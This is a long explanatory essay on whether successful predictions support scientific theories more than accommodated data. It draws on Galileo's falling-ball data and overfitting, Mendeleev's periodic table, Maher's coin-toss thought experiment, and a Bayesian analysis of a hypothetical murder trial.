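The law from physics ranks first, followed by the cubic and then the exact curve, even though the exact curve fits the data more closely than the cubic does. The quadratic ranks last because it misses by up to 14 punti, which is hard to explain if Galileo's errors were about 4 punti. It would rank above the exact curve only if his errors had a standard deviation of roughly 10 punti or more.

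The exact curve scores better than the quadratic, despite its very poor prediction for the seventh release, because Akaike's score estimates accuracy for repeated measurements at the same seven heights. The score does not guarantee accuracy at heights outside that range.

Akaike's approach also avoids a difficulty with an older defence of simple laws. In 1921 Dorothy Wrinch and Harold Jeffreys proposed giving simpler equations higher prior probabilities. Popper objected, as the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science recounts, that simpler theories are often *less* probable. Every quadratic is also a cubic whose last coefficient happens to be zero, so "the true curve is a quadratic" cannot be more probable than "the true curve is a cubic". Akaike's score concerns the accuracy of predictions, and a quadratic fitted to noisy data can predict better than a cubic fitted to the same data even if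 the true curve is a cubic. (The averaged likelihood used for Mercury penalises adjustable parameters too, but it requires someone to say beforehand what values they might take.)

Fatollahi and Alishahi (2022), in *Simplicity and the sub family problem for model selection*, argue that scores like this one are reliable only if there was a reason, independent of the data, for considering each formula. Someone who tries thousands of two-parameter formulas will probably find one that fits Galileo's numbers by luck, and the penalty of two does not correct for the number of formulas tried. The law from physics meets this condition because it follows from how balls roll and fall.

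### Penny and Annie

The risk of overfitting may explain why people trust predictions more than accommodations. Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, argue for this with two imaginary scientists who end up with the same data. Penny Predictor builds her theory from the first part of the data and then accurately predicts the rest, while Annie Accommodator builds hers after seeing all of it. Hitchcock and Sober ask whether we should expect Penny's theory to do better on future data.

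Suppose Penny sees the results of Galileo's six lower releases and announces that the seventh distance will be 570, but does not reveal her formula. An exact curve through her six points would have given 389, so her success is good evidence that she did not overfit. Annie reports a formula that fits all seven distances closely, but the sixth-degree polynomial would too, and we cannot tell from her report whether she used it. Penny's theory therefore deserves more trust here.

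That advantage disappears once both scientists show their formulas, because we can then calculate Akaike's score for each, and knowing who predicted what doesn't improve the comparison. It also disappears if they propose the same theory. If both use the law from physics, Annie's values for *A* and *B* are likely to be slightly better than Penny's, because Annie estimated them from seven measurements and Penny from six.

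Accommodation is also acceptable when the method leaves little room for overfitting. In another of Hitchcock and Sober's examples, Marsha measures her desk, reads 150 centimetres off the tape, and concludes that the desk is between 149 and 151 centimetres wide. She built her hypothesis to fit the measurement, but we would believe her without asking her to predict the width first.

Hitchcock and Sober thus defend prediction only as a clue to how well a theory balances fit and simplicity, and only for people who cannot check that balance directly. They take no position on how often scientists are in that situation. It is probably common, since a published formula seldom comes with a record of the alternatives its author tried.

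Douglas and Magnus add in *State of the field* that the argument covers only the step from data to the pattern behind them, such as the width of a desk or the path of a ball. It does not by itself show that prediction matters in choosing between deeper theories that explain such patterns. Hitchcock and Sober do suggest extending it to such theories, by treating the claim that the sun or the earth is at the centre of the planets' motions as a formula with adjustable details.

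However, Dellsén (2021) argues in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction* that accommodated data are less likely than predicted data to have been manipulated or fabricated. A scientist who has publicly predicted 570 has a motive to find 570, whereas one with no theory yet has no particular number to aim for. Brush had a similar worry about the astronomers of 1919, who knew the deflection Einstein had predicted when they judged their plates.

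### Can data support a hypothesis built to fit them?

Some philosophers go much further than Hitchcock and Sober and hold that data used to build a hypothesis can never support it. Ronald Giere argued in 1984 that if the known facts were used to construct the hypothesis, "these facts had no chance of refuting the hypothesis", so their agreement with it is no evidence that it is true.

This describes the sixth-degree polynomial well but fails as a general rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports two simple counterexamples. Howson imagines an urn with an unknown proportion of black and white tickets. Someone draws many tickets, putting each one back before the next draw, and then proposes that the proportion in the urn is close to the proportion drawn.

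Suppose that 620 of 1,000 draws are black, and we use this result to form the hypothesis that between 59% and 65% of the tickets are black. The draws obviously support the hypothesis, even though it was based on them: the result is about four trillion times more probable if the proportion is 62% than if it is 50%. Howson argues that Giere confused an experiment with its result. The draws could have come out in many other ways, most of which would have counted against the claim that the proportion is about 62%.

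Mayo's example is a class's average score on the SAT, an American university entrance test. A teacher adds up the scores, divides by the number of students, and proposes that the result is the class's average. The teacher built this hypothesis from the scores, and the same scores establish it beyond reasonable doubt.

Mayo attributes Giere's mistake to an ambiguity in saying that the fit was guaranteed "no matter what". The teacher's procedure will produce an average that fits the scores whatever they are, but it will not produce a fit if the hypothesis is false, because a false average would not match the scores. By her standard, the hypothesis about the average has passed a severe test, but the exact polynomial has not, because the procedure that produced it would have given a perfect fit even if the true curve were very different.

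Both counterexamples depend on assumptions that nobody doubts, that Howson's urn contains tickets in some fixed proportion and that a class has some average. The philosopher John Worrall built an account of accommodation on this point. In his view, a theory usually has a core claim that leaves some parameters open, and data used to set a parameter support the resulting value only if the core has independent support.

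Worrall's example is the wavelength of sodium light, the yellow light of some street lamps. According to the wave theory, light passing through two narrow slits should form alternating bright and dark bands, or fringes, on a screen. The theory doesn't say what wavelength sodium light has, but the spacing of the fringes reveals it. If the slits are half a millimetre apart, the screen is two metres away and the bright fringes are 2.36 millimetres apart, then the wavelength is

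$$\frac{2.36\ \text{mm} \times 0.5\ \text{mm}}{2{,}000\ \text{mm}} = 0.00059\ \text{mm}$$

For anyone who already accepts the wave theory, this is excellent evidence that the wavelength is 0.00059 millimetres. But it gives a doubter no reason to accept the theory, because a spacing of 2 or 3 millimetres would have given a different wavelength. Worrall calls this support *conditional*.

With the wavelength set, the theory makes definite predictions for other experiments. If the same light passes through a single slit a tenth of a millimetre wide, the first dark band should appear 11.8 millimetres from the centre of the screen. Nobody used that measurement to set the wavelength, so finding the band there would support both the wavelength value and the wave theory.

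The same experiment can provide both kinds of support. Adjusting the wavelength lets the wave theory match any fringe spacing, but it doesn't explain why the fringes are evenly spaced or why there are fringes at all. Those features support the theory even when the size of the spacing does not. Similarly, two of Galileo's seven measurements are enough to set the two parameters of the law from physics, and the other five could then have disagreed with it. Their agreement to within a few punti is evidence for the law. The sixth-degree polynomial needs all seven measurements to set its coefficients, so none remain to test it.

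Howson, who rejects predictivism, gets a similar result from prior probabilities. Suppose two theories start out equally probable, and one implies a fact while the other needs a parameter set to match it. The second theory with its parameter set is a more specific claim than the same theory with the parameter open, so its prior probability can't be higher and will usually be lower. Given the fact, the first theory is therefore usually more probable than the fitted version of the second, regardless of when the fact was discovered.

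In his later work, Worrall also asks whether a theorist needed a fact to arrive at the theory, instead of whether the theorist used it. Newcomb needed Mercury's orbit to choose his exponent, but Einstein could have reached his final equations without it, which removes most of the doubt about Einstein. The equations' agreement with the orbit therefore supports his theory unconditionally.

### What could the theory not have fitted?

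Psychologists often support a theory by showing that its equations, once fitted, match the results of an experiment closely. Roberts and Pashler, in *How persuasive is a good fit?* (2000), call this a mistake. They argue that a reader cannot tell how much a good fit should count without knowing three further things:

- what results the theory could not have fitted
- how firmly the data exclude those results, given the errors of measurement
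- whether any of those results was plausible to begin with

The sixth-degree polynomial fails on the first point because it could have fitted any seven distances. The law from physics could not have fitted distances that shrink as the release gets higher, and Galileo's errors of a few punti are small enough to exclude such a pattern. But excluding it counts for little on the third point, because nobody expects a ball released from higher up to land closer to the table. A better argument for the law is that it also excludes plausible results. Someone might reasonably have guessed that the distances would grow in proportion to the height, or to its square root. Based on the lowest release, the first guess would put the ball at 2,530 punti for the highest release and the second would put it at 800, but it landed at 573.

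Roberts and Pashler also claim that psychology seems to have no examples of a theory that was supported mainly by good fits and led to demonstrable progress. Vanpaemel (2020), in *Strong theory testing using the prior predictive and the data prior*, restates their main point as a requirement that the theory could plausibly have failed the test. This is close to Popper's idea of a risky prediction, but it applies to data already in hand, because a theorist can work out what the theory excludes after the experiment as well as before it.

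### Do simpler formulas predict better?

Both Akaike's penalty and the story of the exact curve suggest that extra parameters make for worse predictions. Dubova, Chandramouli and colleagues (2025), in *Is Ockham's razor losing its edge?*, review the evidence and find that this holds only under certain conditions. (Ockham's razor is the maxim that explanations should be no more complicated than necessary.)

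A theory can be simple because it has few parts or because it could fit few patterns of data. These often go together, but quantum electrodynamics, the theory of light and charged particles, has many parts and still makes extremely precise predictions. Conversely, a formula with a single adjustable parameter can trace almost any shape, even the outline of an elephant. The number of parameters is therefore only a rough guide to how many patterns a formula could have fitted, which is what matters for evidence.

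Simplifying a model helps when the simplifying assumptions are correct and hurts when they are wrong. For example, Dubova and colleagues find little evidence that complex models are better at predicting whether offenders will be convicted again than simple models based on a few important variables. Simplicity hurt Galileo's quadratic because its assumptions were wrong.

Surprisingly, models with far more parameters than data points can still predict well. As the number of parameters grows, the error on new data first falls and then rises, as the usual account of overfitting implies. But when the number of parameters grows well past the number of data points, the error can fall again, which statisticians call *double descent*. In one demonstration, the data came from a cubic curve with noise added. A straight line and a polynomial of degree 20 predicted badly, while a cubic and a polynomial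 of degree 1,000 predicted well.

The polynomial of degree 1,000 succeeds because of how the computer chooses it. Only one sixth-degree polynomial passes through seven given points, and it may swing wildly between and beyond them. Infinitely many polynomials of degree 1,000 pass through the same points, and common fitting procedures tend to pick a smooth one. The procedure therefore favors simplicity in a way that can't be seen from the number of parameters. Some statisticians call it "benign" overfitting when a model fits noisy data exactly and still predicts well. *What is overfitting* (2021) connects this puzzle to the dispute over whether fitted data can support a hypothesis.

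The philosopher Eric Winsberg concludes in *Cutting-edge science has moved beyond Occam's Razor* that scientific progress no longer requires simple theories, citing AlphaFold, a machine-learning system that predicts the shapes of proteins. Dubova and colleagues are more cautious, and recommend using simple and complex models for different purposes. On either view, a perfect fit to old data is no more persuasive than before. A model of degree 1,000 could have fitted almost anything, so evidence for it has to come from data that were not used to fit it.

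Where those data come from also matters. Dubova and colleagues consider it an open question how well such models carry over to entirely new settings. For a release from 900 punti, between two of Galileo's heights, his exact curve gives 543 punti and the law from physics about 555, so a test there would hardly have shown that the curve was wrong. A test at 1,200 punti would have, since the curve gives 1,061 there and the law about 600.

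## Mendeleev's missing elements: did successful predictions count for more?

One way to test a pattern fitted to known data is to extend it to cases nobody has observed. The Russian chemist Dmitri Mendeleev did this with the chemical elements from 1869, and within twenty years chemists had found three new elements much like ones he had described. Philosophers disagree about whether those three discoveries gave more support to his periodic table than all the elements already known when he drew it.

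### The gaps in the table

By 1869 chemists recognised 63 elements, though one of them, didymium, later turned out to be a mixture of two. Mendeleev listed them in order of atomic weight, the weight of an atom compared with that of hydrogen, and noticed that similar elements recur at intervals. Lithium (7), sodium (23) and potassium (39), for example, are all soft metals that react with water. He called this the periodic law. In the table he published in 1871, the elements in each column combine with oxygen in the same proportions.

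Sometimes the next element by atomic weight did not belong in the next column. After zinc, at 65, the next known element was arsenic, at 75. Weight order alone would have put arsenic below aluminium, but it behaves like phosphorus, two columns further on. Mendeleev therefore placed it below phosphorus and left two spaces, below aluminium and silicon, for elements weighing about 68 and 72. He left another between calcium (40) and titanium (48), for an element weighing about 44. Lente (2019), in *Where Mendeleev was wrong*, counts 29 blanks. Mendeleev wrote an expected weight in only four of them.

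Mendeleev named each missing element by adding the Sanskrit word *eka* ("one") to the name of a known element in the same column. He usually predicted its properties by averaging those of its neighbours on all four sides. He demonstrated the method on selenium, whose atomic weight was already known to be 79. Its neighbours weigh 32, 75, 80 and 127.5, which gives an average of 78.6. But he did not always follow this rule. Scerri and Worrall (2001), in *Prediction and the Periodic Table*, find that it gives 70.9 for eka-aluminium, whereas he published lower figures without explaining why.

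In 1870 he also predicted the atomic volumes of the three elements (atomic weight divided by density), from which the predicted densities below follow.

| Element | Found | Atomic weight: predicted, measured | Atomic volume: predicted, measured | Density (g/cm³): predicted, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallium (eka-aluminium) | 1875 | 68, 69.7 | 11.5, 11.8 | 5.9, 5.9 |
| Scandium (eka-boron) | 1879 | 44, 45.0 | 15, 15.1 | 2.9, 3.0 |
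| Germanium (eka-silicon) | 1886 | 72, 72.6 | 13, 13.6 | 5.5, 5.3 |

The French chemist Paul-Émile Lecoq de Boisbaudran discovered gallium without knowing of Mendeleev's prediction. He first measured its density as 4.7, a fifth below Mendeleev's figure. Mendeleev objected that the sample must be impure, and when Lecoq purified the metal and remeasured it, he got 5.9. Scerri and Worrall think it unlikely that Lecoq was deferring to Mendeleev, because he had at first denied that gallium was the predicted element and always insisted that his discovery owed nothing to Mendeleev. Modern measurements also give 5.9, so the second figure was right whatever his motives.

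### Hits and misses

Mendeleev was sometimes badly wrong even about these three. He expected gallium to melt somewhere between indium, at 155 °C, and aluminium, at 660 °C, but it melts at 30 °C. In 1879 he argued that one should have expected the low melting point, citing trends in neighbouring columns that he had never used before. Scerri and Worrall call this explanation ad hoc and find no sign that it convinced anyone.

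Mendeleev also changed the accepted weights of some known elements to fit his table, and chemists could test these changes as predictions. He doubled uranium's weight from 120 to 240 and lowered beryllium's from 14 to 9.4. Lars Nilson and Otto Pettersson later confirmed the new value for beryllium from a gaseous compound, by a method that did not depend on the table. His prediction for tellurium was wrong. Tellurium belongs before iodine but seemed to be heavier, so he assumed that its true weight was only 125. It is in fact heavier than iodine. Chemists now order the elements by the number of protons in the nucleus, which usually but not always gives the same order as weight.

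Many of the other elements Mendeleev predicted do not exist. Lente lists 24 predictions in Mendeleev's writings, ten of which correspond to elements that chemists later found. The chemist and historian Eric Scerri, in a comment on the Oxford University Press blog, counts nine discoveries out of 18 predictions. He had earlier counted eight successes and seven failures, which he described as a success rate of half. The totals differ because some of the predictions were only a question mark in a draft. On any of these counts, the three famous successes make Mendeleev's record look better than it was.

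Stewart (2018), in *Mendeleev's predictions*, thinks such counts are too harsh on Mendeleev, who described only three missing elements in detail. Five of the seven failures on Scerri's scorecard fall in one region of the table, where Mendeleev had no room for the rare earths, a long run of very similar metals. Stewart regards these five as one mistake repeated. The other two were supposed elements lighter than hydrogen, one of them the ether that physicists then thought carried light, and Stewart considers them irrelevant to the rest of the table. It seems fair to count failures with a common cause as one, but then successes with a common cause, such as the two missing elements that Mendeleev correctly placed below manganese, should be counted together too.

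Most of these failures became known only after 1886, so they can't have affected what chemists thought of the table in the 1880s. The rare earths could have, because between the discoveries of gallium and germanium chemists also found samarium, holmium and thulium, for which Mendeleev had left no suitable places.

### What impressed the chemists?

The philosopher Patrick Maher argued in 1988 that chemists were sceptical of Mendeleev's table until Lecoq found gallium, and that after scandium was found too, they fully expected the third element, germanium. By Maher's count, Mendeleev's case for germanium rested on 62 elements in 1871 and 64 in 1879. Maher thought two more elements could not explain such a change of attitude unless chemists gave them extra weight because Mendeleev had predicted them. Peter Lipton wrote in 1991 that "sixty accommodations paled next to two predictions", where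 the accommodations are the already known elements that Mendeleev fitted into his table.

Even if confidence did rise that much, likelihoods can explain it. Suppose that in 1871 a chemist thought there was a 20% chance that Mendeleev's four numbered gaps marked real elements. If they did not, a new element's weight might fall anywhere up to 240, and it had a 16 in 240 chance, or one in 15, of coming within two units of one of the four predicted weights. If the gaps were real, assume for simplicity that the next discovery was certain to match one. Gallium then raises the chemist's probability from 20% to 79%, and scandium raises it to 98%.

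The 62 known elements could not have done this, because Mendeleev had placed the gaps to suit them. Worrall's distinction between conditional and unconditional support applies here too. The calculation favors Mendeleev too much because it ignores the rare earths, but it gives no extra weight to predicting a discovery before it happened. The result would be the same if Lecoq had discovered gallium in 1868 and Mendeleev had not heard about it. Similarly, because Lecoq worked independently of the table, Scerri and Worrall regard it as a historical accident that he found gallium after 1871 and not before. They call it "frankly bizarre" to think that an earlier discovery would have counted for much less.

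Scerri and Worrall also doubt that attitudes changed as Maher describes. Maher and Lipton cite only one piece of evidence, the Davy Medal that the Royal Society gave Mendeleev in 1882. But the Society gave it jointly to Lothar Meyer, a German chemist who had drawn up nearly the same table and predicted no new elements. In its citation, the Society praised the "marvellous regularity" among the known elements and did not mention gallium or scandium. Akeroyd (2003), in a reply with the same title as their paper, *Prediction and the Periodic Table*, objects that Scerri and Worrall make too much of this omission. The objection has some merit, since a citation for two people would naturally dwell on what they had both done. Still, it is odd that Meyer shared the medal if the predictions mattered most.

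The historian Stephen Brush went through chemistry journals and textbooks of the period, chiefly American and British, and found that the periodic law received little attention until chemists began to fill the gaps. He concluded that they gave a predicted element more weight than a known one, "But not thirty-one times as much!" (Thirty-one is Maher's 62 known elements divided by the two predicted ones.) Brush nevertheless ranked the law's account of the known elements first among the chemists' reasons for accepting it, the corrected atomic weights second, and the new elements third. Both claims can be true if each new element counted for more than each known one, but the known ones, being so numerous, counted for more in total.

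Scerri and Worrall read Brush's figures as evidence against him. Of 197 journal articles between 1871 and 1890 that mentioned the periodic law, 132 did not mention the successful predictions. Of 244 textbooks, 76 mentioned the law, and 33 of those left out the predictions. Even in the last five years of the period, eight of the 32 textbooks that covered the law left them out.

That is less damaging than they suggest. Of the 76 textbooks, 43 mentioned two or three rare elements that most readers would never handle, which is a good deal of attention. But an author may have included the predictions because they made a striking story, so the number of mentions doesn't show how far the predictions raised authors' confidence in the law.

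Scerri and Worrall's best case is argon, an unreactive gas that Lord Rayleigh and William Ramsay announced in 1895. Its atomic weight appeared to be about 40, and the periodic table had no space for an element of that weight. Rayleigh and Ramsay suggested it might be a mixture of two gases, 93.3% of one with an atomic weight of 37 and 6.7% of another with an atomic weight of 82, both of which would have fitted. Mendeleev preferred to think it was a form of nitrogen with three atoms per molecule. Neither idea caught on, because the only reason to believe either was that it made argon fit the table.

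Chemists eventually added a new column for argon and similar gases. This was accommodation, but it could have failed, because the other gases had to fit into the same column, each at the right point in the order of weights. (Argon is slightly out of order, since it is a little heavier than potassium, which follows it.) In 1897 Ramsay used the new column to predict another gas with a weight of about 20, and he and Morris Travers found neon the next year. Scerri and Worrall say that chemists thought the placing of argon as great a success as any of the predictions. But they cite few people in support, including the physicist Arthur Rücker, who said beforehand that a successful placing would strengthen belief in the table, and Mendeleev, who called it a "glorious confirmation".

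Scerri, in *Response to Barnes's critique of Scerri and Worrall*, says that his joint paper with Worrall aimed only to show that accommodation was about as important as prediction. Pulkkinen, in *The Value of Completeness*, doubts that the case can support either side, because Mendeleev had to accommodate the known elements before he could predict any others. *State of the field* points out that famous theories often make striking predictions and also accommodate known facts elegantly, so it is hard to tell afterwards which impressed people.

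### Whewell, Mill and Keynes

The general argument is older than the periodic table. In the eighteenth century, many scientists distrusted hypotheses about things nobody could observe, because people could adjust them to fit almost anything. David Hartley, for instance, explained sleep, taste, memory and much else by vibrations in a subtle fluid that filled the nerves.

Barnes, in *The Paradox of Predictivism*, describes how a prediction about light changed this. In 1819 Augustin Fresnel submitted an essay to the French Academy in which he treated light as waves. One of the judges, Siméon Denis Poisson, worked out that if Fresnel was right, the shadow of a small disc should have a bright spot in the middle. That seemed absurd, but François Arago tried the experiment and found the spot. The English philosopher William Whewell concluded that hypotheses about unobservable things were legitimate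 if they led to successes like this one. He argued that a theory could not predict such a surprising result by chance, and so must be true.

John Stuart Mill disagreed. In 1843 he wrote that successful predictions were well suited to impressing "the ignorant vulgar", and that it was strange for scientific thinkers to give them much weight. Whewell's conclusion was too strong, because chance is not the only alternative to truth. Fresnel thought that light waves travelled through an elastic ether, which physicists later abandoned. The bright spot still appears, because it depends on light behaving as a wave and not on what the wave travels through.

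Keynes called the special virtue of prediction imaginary, but he also explained why people believe in it. Someone who proposes a hypothesis before seeing the data usually has some other reason for it, while someone who proposes one merely because it fits the data may not. Suppose the first hypothesis starts with a probability of 10% and the second with 1%, and the same observation favours each over its rivals by 50 to 1. The first rises to about 85% and the second to about 34%. The observation multiplied the odds by 50 in both cases, so the first ends higher only because it started higher, which people can mistake for an effect of prediction. Keynes added that if the first hypothesis had been a mere guess, it would have gained nothing from being proposed before the data.

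Philosophers distinguish two kinds of predictivism, partly in response to arguments like this one. *Strong predictivism* holds that a prediction is better evidence than an accommodation even when everything else about the two cases is the same. *Weak predictivism* holds that a successful prediction is a sign of something else that makes a theory more credible, such as good prior grounds or the absence of overfitting. Someone who can check for that feature directly no longer needs the sign. Keynes's argument counts against the strong view but is compatible with the weak one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that he wrote before anyone drew the distinction, so it is unclear what he would have thought of weak predictivism.

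Douglas and Magnus propose a variation on the weak view, in which prediction has no special value of its own but can be a sign of several different virtues. They think scientists can never check all of these virtues directly, so prediction remains useful in practice.

### A hundred tosses of a coin

Maher supported his reading of Mendeleev with a thought experiment. Someone tosses a fair-looking coin 99 times, and the results form no obvious pattern. One person, the predictor, wrote down all 99 results beforehand and forecast that the hundredth toss would be heads. Another, the accommodator, watches the 99 tosses, recites the results correctly, and then also forecasts heads for the hundredth. Both have stated the same hypothesis about the 100 tosses, and the same 99 results agree with it. Yet almost everyone would trust the predictor more about the last toss.

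Maher explains this by asking how probable it is that each person has a reliable way of foretelling the tosses. To keep things simple, suppose that a method is either always right or no better than guessing, and that the chance of meeting someone with an infallible method is one in a billion. A guesser would get 99 tosses right with a probability of

$$\left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{99}\approx 1.6\times 10^{-30}$$

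An infallible method would get them right with probability 1. The predictor's success therefore favours an infallible method over guessing by about 6 × 10<sup>29</sup> to 1. After allowing for the low prior probability of such a method, the odds are still about 6 × 10<sup>20</sup> to 1 that the predictor has one, so the hundredth toss will almost certainly be heads.

The accommodator could recite the results equally well with or without a method, so the likelihood ratio is 1. The chance that the accommodator can predict tosses is still one in a billion, and the chance of heads on the last toss is barely above a half.

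The strength of the example comes from the number of tosses. If the predictor had called only ten, the ratio would be 1,024 to 1, which is far too small to overcome a prior of one in a billion. And if a thousand people had each guessed ten tosses, we would expect about one of them to get all ten right by luck. So it matters how many predictions Mendeleev made, not just how many came true.

Maher's argument supports weak predictivism. The predictor's success matters because it is evidence of a reliable method, and we would not need that evidence if we could examine the method ourselves. The argument also fits the ordinary use of likelihoods, provided that we describe the evidence fully. We observe the 99 results in both cases, but we observe somebody naming them in advance in only one.

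In 2001, Marc Lange changed one detail of the example, making the 99 results strictly alternate between tails and heads. As before, one person predicted the results and another only watched them, and both now predict that the hundredth toss will continue the pattern. The difference in how much we trust the two people almost disappears, because anyone who sees 99 alternating tosses will conclude that something is making the coin alternate, whether or not someone predicted them.

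Lange concludes that the original contrast was really about whether the results seem connected, not about prediction versus accommodation. A patternless list of results looks like an *arbitrary conjunction*, in which evidence for one claim doesn't support the others, such as "The sun is made of helium and 17 is a prime number." If the first 99 entries in such a list are correct, that gives us no reason to believe the hundredth. But if someone predicted those 99, there is probably a connection between the entries that we have missed. When the tosses alternate, everyone can see the connection.

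Lange suggests that accommodation tends to produce arbitrary conjunctions in real science too. When experiments failed to detect the earth's motion through the ether, the physicist Hendrik Lorentz supplemented his theory of electricity with the hypothesis that moving bodies contract. According to Lange, evidence for either part did not support the other, and Einstein rejected the combination as ad hoc for essentially this reason.

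The periodic table fell somewhere between the two series of tosses. In the first fourteen elements after hydrogen, the repetition was almost as plain as heads and tails, and the Royal Society singled out those elements in its citation. Among heavier elements, Mendeleev had to decide where to leave gaps and which measurements to reject, and he drew about 65 versions of the table over his career. A chemist in 1871 could reasonably see the regularity and still doubt that the gaps stood for undiscovered elements, and the discovery of gallium was most informative about that question.

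### Trusting the theorist

Barnes imagines that you have inherited some money and are considering two financial advisers. Each has an account of the market that fits the last five years of prices, but one gave it before those five years and the other gave it afterwards. Most people would prefer the first adviser. Yet it seems wrong for a theory's credibility to depend on its author's biography, which changes neither the theory nor the prices. Barnes calls this conflict the paradox of predictivism.

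His solution is to consider how a scientist came to *endorse* the theory rather than how anyone built it. To endorse a theory, in his sense, is to publicly give it a probability high enough to put one's reputation at stake. When a respected scientist does this without relying on a particular observation, others can infer that the scientist has further reasons for believing the theory. If the observation then turns out as predicted, it supports those reasons as well as the theory. An accommodation can't do this, because the scientist may have endorsed the theory only because of the observation.

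This fits Mendeleev fairly well. Meyer thought it would be rash to change accepted atomic weights on such an uncertain basis, whereas Mendeleev changed them and insisted that the periodic law was a strict law of nature. Barnes argues that, for other chemists, only the predictions could confirm the beliefs behind this confidence. Those beliefs were also hard to examine directly, since Mendeleev never explained, for example, why he departed from his averaging rule in the case of eka-aluminium.

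Barnes's account is also a form of weak predictivism, and it applies mainly to people who have to rely on someone else's judgement. Barnes allows another reason to prefer predictions, because people who endorse a theory after the facts are known may be yielding to pressure and giving it more credit than their evidence warrants. Lipton similarly worries that theorists "fudge" their theories to fit known facts.

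### Two doctors

Philosophers on both sides appeal to what people find convincing, but Strittmatter, Dewitt and Lagnado (2023), in *Do people prefer prediction over accommodation?*, found that nobody had tested this. They recruited 101 native English speakers online and gave them a story about a patient, Mr Smith, at a hospital where every patient has the same 20 routine tests. One doctor hears his symptoms, diagnoses a disease called Ebrosis, and correctly predicts that tests 2, 7 and 11 will be positive. A second doctor, who doesn't know the first doctor's opinion, hears the same symptoms and sees the test results before diagnosing Morinus. Half the versions of the story presented the doctors in reverse order, which made no detectable difference.

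The participants estimated the probability of each disease and the reliability of each doctor from 0 to 100. On average they thought the predicted diagnosis more probable, but the evidence for a difference was weak. Chance would produce a difference that large about 7% of the time by one statistical test and about 2% by another. They rated the predicting doctor as more reliable, and chance would produce that difference only about 0.3% of the time by either test. Many had no preference, with 37 people giving the predicted diagnosis exactly 50% and 48 giving the other diagnosis exactly 50%.

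They also explained their answers in writing. When asked about the probability of the diseases, 29 people favoured the predicted diagnosis, 13 favoured the other and 59 were indifferent. Most of the 29 took the prediction as a sign that the doctor was knowledgeable or trustworthy, which is close to Maher's argument. Some of the 13 worried that the first doctor had been looking for confirmation, although the doctors had no say in which tests the hospital ran. Of the 59 who were indifferent, 39 pointed out that both doctors had the same evidence, an argument Mill or Keynes might have made.

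Strittmatter and colleagues call their findings tentative. The same participants judged both doctors, so the first doctor's success may have made the test results seem more significant and helped the second doctor too. The story also contains only one successful prediction, whereas a real scientist or doctor might have a long record of them.

The indifferent majority had a better case than it might seem. There are 1,140 ways to choose three tests out of 20, so the first doctor was very unlikely to guess the right three, even knowing that exactly three would be positive. The correct prediction is good evidence that the doctor understands how Mr Smith's symptoms relate to the tests. But if Morinus produces the same three positive results, as the second doctor evidently believes, a doctor could predict them correctly and still diagnose the wrong disease.

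## A murder trial: when the order of discovery matters

A court may have to decide whether a defendant's story fits the evidence because it is true or because he knew the evidence before he told it. In *The Epistemic Value of Novel Predictive Success in Scientific and Criminal Investigations*, Mortera and Thompson (2025) work through a hypothetical murder trial that closely follows a California case in which the defence hired Thompson to help assess the DNA evidence.

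Someone stabbed a drug dealer to death in a dark public park in Long Beach. A police officer saw the defendant running away, and the defendant's clothes had the dealer's blood on them. Shortly before, a local resident had seen the two men and nobody else near the park. The defendant refused to answer police questions. The prosecution argued that he had killed the dealer in a dispute over drugs. His lawyer said the defendant had gone there to buy drugs and had seen a third man stab the dealer, who then stumbled against the defendant.

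Two more pieces of evidence then emerged. The defendant described the killer as "a huge Samoan guy", in a city where Pacific Islanders make up about 1% of the population. A consultant for the defence reported that one DNA profile from the scene matched neither the dealer nor the defendant. The profile was about 300 times more probable if it came from a Samoan than from someone of another group.

### From 50% to 97%

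Mortera and Thompson start with a 50% chance that the defendant was the killer and a 50% chance that he was only a witness. They then estimate how probable each of the first four items would be in either case.

| Evidence | Probability if he was the killer | Probability if he was a witness | Likelihood ratio for guilt | Probability of guilt so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He was running near the scene | 0.99 | 0.8 | 1.24 | 55% |
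| The dealer's blood was on his clothes | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.13 | 58% |
| The resident saw nobody else | 0.9 | 0.1 | 9 | 93% |
| He refused to answer questions | 0.9 | 0.3 | 3 | 97% |

The two researchers chose these probabilities using their own judgement, and they invite readers to try others. None of the probabilities depends on when anyone thought of either story. The dealer's blood was on the defendant's clothes before there was a prosecution or a defence, and nothing a lawyer said later could change how likely a witness to the stabbing was to get blood on him.

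The figure of 0.8 for the blood seems generous to the defence. Most people who watch a stabbing don't get blood on their clothes, and the lawyer's story includes a stumble to explain why the defendant did. If a witness had a 10% chance of being bloodied, the ratio for that item would be 9 instead of 1.13. It still wouldn't matter when the lawyer came up with the story, but the need for the extra detail would weaken the defence's case, just as adjustable parameters weakened the repairs proposed by Newton's defenders.

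### What a guilty man would say

Mortera and Thompson enter all the evidence into a *Bayesian network*, a diagram of linked probabilities that a computer updates with each new fact. Multiplying likelihood ratios by hand gives nearly the same answers and makes it easier to see where they come from.

The DNA profile was 302 times as likely to come from a Samoan as from a non-Samoan. If the defendant was a witness, there was a 1% chance that the killer was Samoan, so the profile was 0.01 × 302 + 0.99 × 1, or about 4, times as likely as it would be from a non-Samoan. If the defendant was the killer, this ratio is 1, assuming that the unidentified DNA then came from someone who was not Samoan. The profile therefore favours innocence by 4 to 1, which lowers the probability of guilt from 97% to 90%. This holds whether or not the defendant had read the report, because the profile depends only on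 who left the DNA.

Suppose the defendant had not seen the report when he said the killer was Samoan. Mortera and Thompson put the chance that a guilty man would invent a Samoan killer at 5%. They considered 1%, to match the population, but thought that stereotypes of Samoan men as big and tough would make a guilty man more likely to choose one. An innocent man would name a Samoan if he had seen one, and given the DNA there is a 75% chance that he had. The statement therefore favours innocence by 75 to 5, or 15 to 1, and the probability of guilt falls to about 38%. The full network gives 36%.

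Now suppose he had read the report before he spoke. Mortera and Thompson think a guilty man would then be certain to blame a Samoan. An innocent man would do so if he had seen one, and their table also gives him a 50% chance of doing so if he had seen someone else. An innocent man's overall chance of blaming a Samoan is therefore about 88%. The statement now slightly favours guilt, by 100 to 88, and the probability of guilt is about 91%. The full network also gives a probability over 90%.

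| | He spoke without knowing of the report | He had read the report |
|---|---|---|
| DNA profile | 4 to 1 for innocence | 4 to 1 for innocence |
| Statement that the killer was Samoan | 15 to 1 for innocence | 1.1 to 1 for guilt |
| Probability of guilt | 38% | 91% |

Nearly all of the difference comes from the probability that a guilty man would name a Samoan, which rises from 5% to 100%. If the court can't find out whether he had read the report, the network gives 84%.

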